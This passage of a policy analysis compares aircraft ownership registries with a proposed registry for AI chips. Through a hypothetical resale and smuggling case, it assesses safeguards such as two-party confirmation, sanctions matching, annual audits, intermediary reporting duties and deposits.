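The checks seem quick. World Commerce Review's *Excellence & innovation in aviation regulation*, a promotional article, says that Cayman typically approves an owner's due diligence in two to three business days, within a registration process of three to six weeks. Honest owners also face some extra paperwork, since a notary must certify certain identity documents for Cayman, according to Chambers' *Aviation Finance and Leasing 2025* (2025). The charges in the table come from Williams's guide, Cayman Resident's *Aircraft Registration* and the Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's *Customer Support*.

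| Registry | Check on the owner | Main charge | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | Due diligence, including a company's beneficial owners | An annual fee that depends on weight | 2–3 business days for the check |
| Isle of Man | Owner must be a qualified person | £9,499 for a small jet, including airworthiness and operating approvals | One working day is possible for registration alone |
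| Bermuda | Owner must be a qualified person | No registration fee, but $100 per 500 kg for an airworthiness certificate | A few days for the check |
| United States | Mostly the applicant's signed statement | $5 | Weeks or months for the whole application |

A rule about beneficial interests does not always reveal the beneficial owner. A company normally owns its property outright, so in law its shareholders may have no beneficial interest in its aircraft. Someone who does not qualify to register an aircraft can therefore often register it through a company that does. The law firm Ogier says that many Cayman owners use a Cayman company, and the Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority tells people who are not eligible that they may be able to incorporate in another authorised jurisdiction. The Authority's *Change of Ownership* includes a certificate of incorporation and a list of directors among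 the documents to submit, but no document naming the beneficial owner, although the application form may include a question about one.

These registries are also small. Bermuda's oversaw more than 900 aircraft in 2022, most of them commercial. The Isle of Man's had about 400 in March 2022 and had registered more than 1,000 since 2007, according to AIN's *Isle of Man Register Ditches Russian Private Aircraft* (2022). Williams gives its current size as about 1,000, which may be the cumulative figure. The island averaged one or two registrations a week over that period, while the FAA receives about 300 applications every working day. The island's staff can read each file closely, but a national chip ledger would have to automate much of the work.

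None of these registries appears to publish how many applicants it rejects or how many false owners it later discovers, so there is no outcome data for judging how well the vetting works. The 2022 sanctions on Russia were a partial test. The Isle of Man quickly removed 18 aircraft linked to sanctioned people and companies, more than 4 percent of its register of about 400. Officials could evidently connect those aircraft to their owners, although press reports and other countries' lists may have helped them. The vetting had not kept these owners out, but many were probably not yet sanctioned when they registered.

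### Confirmation by both buyer and seller

Millbrook and Harrow Lane could both confirm the March sale online and attach the same list of serial numbers. If their accounts were already verified, the ledger could change that day instead of listing Millbrook as the owner for another 14 weeks. Requiring both parties to confirm would also block a thief who tried to register Millbrook's chips with a forged bill of sale. A broker registered 22 aircraft with forged bills of sale, and the FAA did not ask the real owners. The International Registry for aircraft already requires consent from both parties for most entries.

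An honest buyer would sometimes have to wait for a slow seller. If the seller had gone bankrupt or disappeared, the buyer would need another way to prove the sale, such as a court order. Resellers often pass on servers without unpacking them, so they would also have trouble if the ledger required an electronic signature from each chip.

The rule does nothing about the September resale, since Harrow Lane and the broker both want to keep it secret. It would help only if a later buyer tried to register. If the Oregon studio applied, for example, the ledger's operator would ask Harrow Lane, as the registered owner, to confirm a sale to the studio, and Harrow Lane would have to explain how a broker got its servers.

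### Searchable identifiers and sanctions matching

Suppose customs officers abroad open a crate in October and find one of the 48 exported chips. If they can send its serial number to the ledger's staff, a search will return Harrow Lane's name and the serial numbers of the other 255 chips. This would be the first evidence of the September resale.

Searching by person could also help. If Harrow Lane's paid manager also signed for five other companies, a common identifier for the manager would link the companies' servers. The FAA's aircraft records had no such identifier in 2020.

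To keep the records searchable, honest owners would need to do little more than maintain an accurate spreadsheet. But if the ledger were public, Millbrook's competitors could count its chips, so Millbrook might want to limit who can search by owner. A search also needs a starting point, such as a seized chip or a suspicious name, and someone can replace a chip's label. In *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024), Convergence Analysis judged that security features on the chip would be difficult to implement and that people could probably bypass them. Newer Nvidia chips have a cryptographic identity, which at least makes a false label easier to detect.

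Automatic sanctions matching would catch the event of 15 January 2029. If the ledger has the businessman's name and date of birth, a nightly comparison with the government's list would flag Harrow Lane by the next morning. The FAA lacked such matching and gave a dealer certificate to a company that the Treasury had already blocked. The match would come four months after the eight servers left, but it would give officials a reason to visit the data centre in Nevada, where they would find 24 servers instead of 32.

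Some honest owners would share a name with a sanctioned person. If the ledger listed 50,000 people and 0.2 percent of them matched by accident (illustrative figures), staff would have to clear 100 innocent people. Dates of birth would settle most of these cases quickly.

The match fails if Harrow Lane named the cousin. Even a successful match achieves little unless officials can refuse or revoke a registration because of it, and the FAA says it cannot do either. The Isle of Man has this power. Its rules prohibit registering any aircraft that a sanctioned person owns, operates or charters, according to the Isle of Man Government's *Sanctions Russia*.

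The island also set out to exclude all Russian and Belarusian business, as the Isle of Man Government's *Isle of Man strengthens economic pressure on Russia* announced. That policy would shut out owners who were not under sanctions, and it did not necessarily stop sanctioned owners from flying. Manx Radio's *An investigative journalist says the aircraft are now registered elsewhere* reports that the removed aircraft were registered elsewhere, whereas an accelerator could operate without being on any register.

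### Confirming the entry while the chips are still useful

Under the FAA's seven-year rule, Harrow Lane does not have to confirm anything until the chips are more than eight years old and probably out of service. The FAA had forecast that such a long period would lead to far more wrong entries, even for aircraft.

If the ledger required annual confirmation, Harrow Lane would have to account for all 256 chips on 30 June 2029, less than ten months after the unreported resale. It would probably lie, so an inspector would need to check. If the inspector asked to see ten chips, chosen at random by serial number, there would be about a 95 percent chance that at least one was among the 64 missing. With newer chips, the owner's software could collect a signed reply from each chip, and the inspector could visit only where replies were missing.

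Millbrook could automate the yearly report for a large fleet, while the studio could fill in a short form for its 16 chips. Both would have to explain chips that were broken or away for repair. To limit the burden, the reporting requirement could end after seven or eight years, unless old chips turned out to be more useful than expected.

Harrow Lane might claim that the missing chips had failed and a recycler had destroyed them. The ledger could require a certificate from the recycler, but Harrow Lane could forge one. Harrow Lane could also borrow servers for the day of the visit, although checking each chip's electronic identity would expose this.

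### Duties on intermediaries

The data centre's staff are the most likely to notice the September resale, because they see eight servers leave the building. If the operator had to report any removal of registered servers within two days, this one would appear in the ledger almost immediately, sooner than any other safeguard would reveal it. The law could also require the intermediary who formed Harrow Lane to find out who his client was, and the broker to check the ledger before buying.

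Most aircraft intermediaries have no such duty, although a similar duty led a bank to drop the Lebanese politician whose aircraft it held in trust. These duties are useful partly because a single intermediary may handle many owners. GAO connected one registered agent with 965 aircraft registrations, about 300 of which belonged to likely shell companies or used noncitizen or voting trusts. If that agent had been required to know its clients, the government could have learned about hundreds of aircraft by auditing one firm.

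The Isle of Man applies a version of this to companies. According to the Isle of Man Financial Services Authority, a company's legal owners must tell a nominated officer who its beneficial owners are, and the officer reports them to the government. The evidence must come from a reliable and independent source, and failing to provide the information is an offence.

Intermediaries would pass the cost on to honest customers, and some would refuse foreign clients rather than check them. Somebody would also have to read the reports generated when a company moves servers for repair. The duty also depends on the intermediary's honesty. Debra Mercer-Erwin, the trustee who went to prison for helping drug traffickers, said her company collected its clients' passports and addresses. Harrow Lane could avoid the data centre's duty by keeping the servers in its own warehouse.

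### A consequence for unregistered chips

The Oregon studio did not check the ledger, because its two servers work without an entry. Suppose chipmakers provided repairs and software updates only to a chip's registered owner. When one of the studio's chips fails in spring 2029, the maker looks up the serial number and finds Harrow Lane listed as the owner. The studio's invoice identifies the broker, and the broker's records, if he kept any, show the September sale.

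The ledger needs a consequence that buyers will notice. The FAA once had roughly 17,000 aircraft stuck as "Sale Reported", even though their buyers could not lawfully fly them. Many of those buyers may have had no plans to fly or may have expected nobody to check.

The studio has paid $480,000 for its servers at the example's price, and its only mistake was to trust the broker. Cutting off its support at once would harm an innocent owner, as the FAA did when it grounded all of Southern Aircraft Consultancy's aircraft. A better rule would give the studio 60 days of normal support while it registers and require it to keep the servers where they are.

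A deposit would give buyers a reason to register before anything breaks. The maker could collect 5 percent of the price, or $1,500 a chip, and return it to the registered owner in five yearly payments of $300. The studio would receive $4,800 a year for registering its 16 chips. But Harrow Lane would risk at most $96,000 on the 64 chips it sold, in a sale worth about $1.9 million, so the deposit would do more to get careless owners to register than to deter smugglers.

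None of this affects the 48 chips abroad if their new owner never asks the maker for help. He can buy spare parts from other smugglers and use old software. Even the rule against flying without valid papers failed when a government ignored it. In March 2022 Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates of aircraft operating under its agreement with Russia. The Irish Aviation Authority also withdrew permission to fly from Irish-registered aircraft, but it found that some kept flying and that Russia had registered foreign aircraft while they were still on their old registers. Much of the harm fell on honest owners. According to Palazzo (2022), in *Bermuda suspends certification of Russian aircraft*, the Bermuda suspension affected hundreds of jetliners owned by foreign leasing companies.

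With all eight safeguards in place, the data centre's report would probably expose the resale within two days, perhaps before the broker had shipped anything. If Harrow Lane had used its own warehouse, the next likely warning would be the sanctions match in January. If it had also named the cousin, the resale might stay hidden until an inspector asked for ten chips in June 2029. By then, the 48 chips would have been abroad for about eight months.
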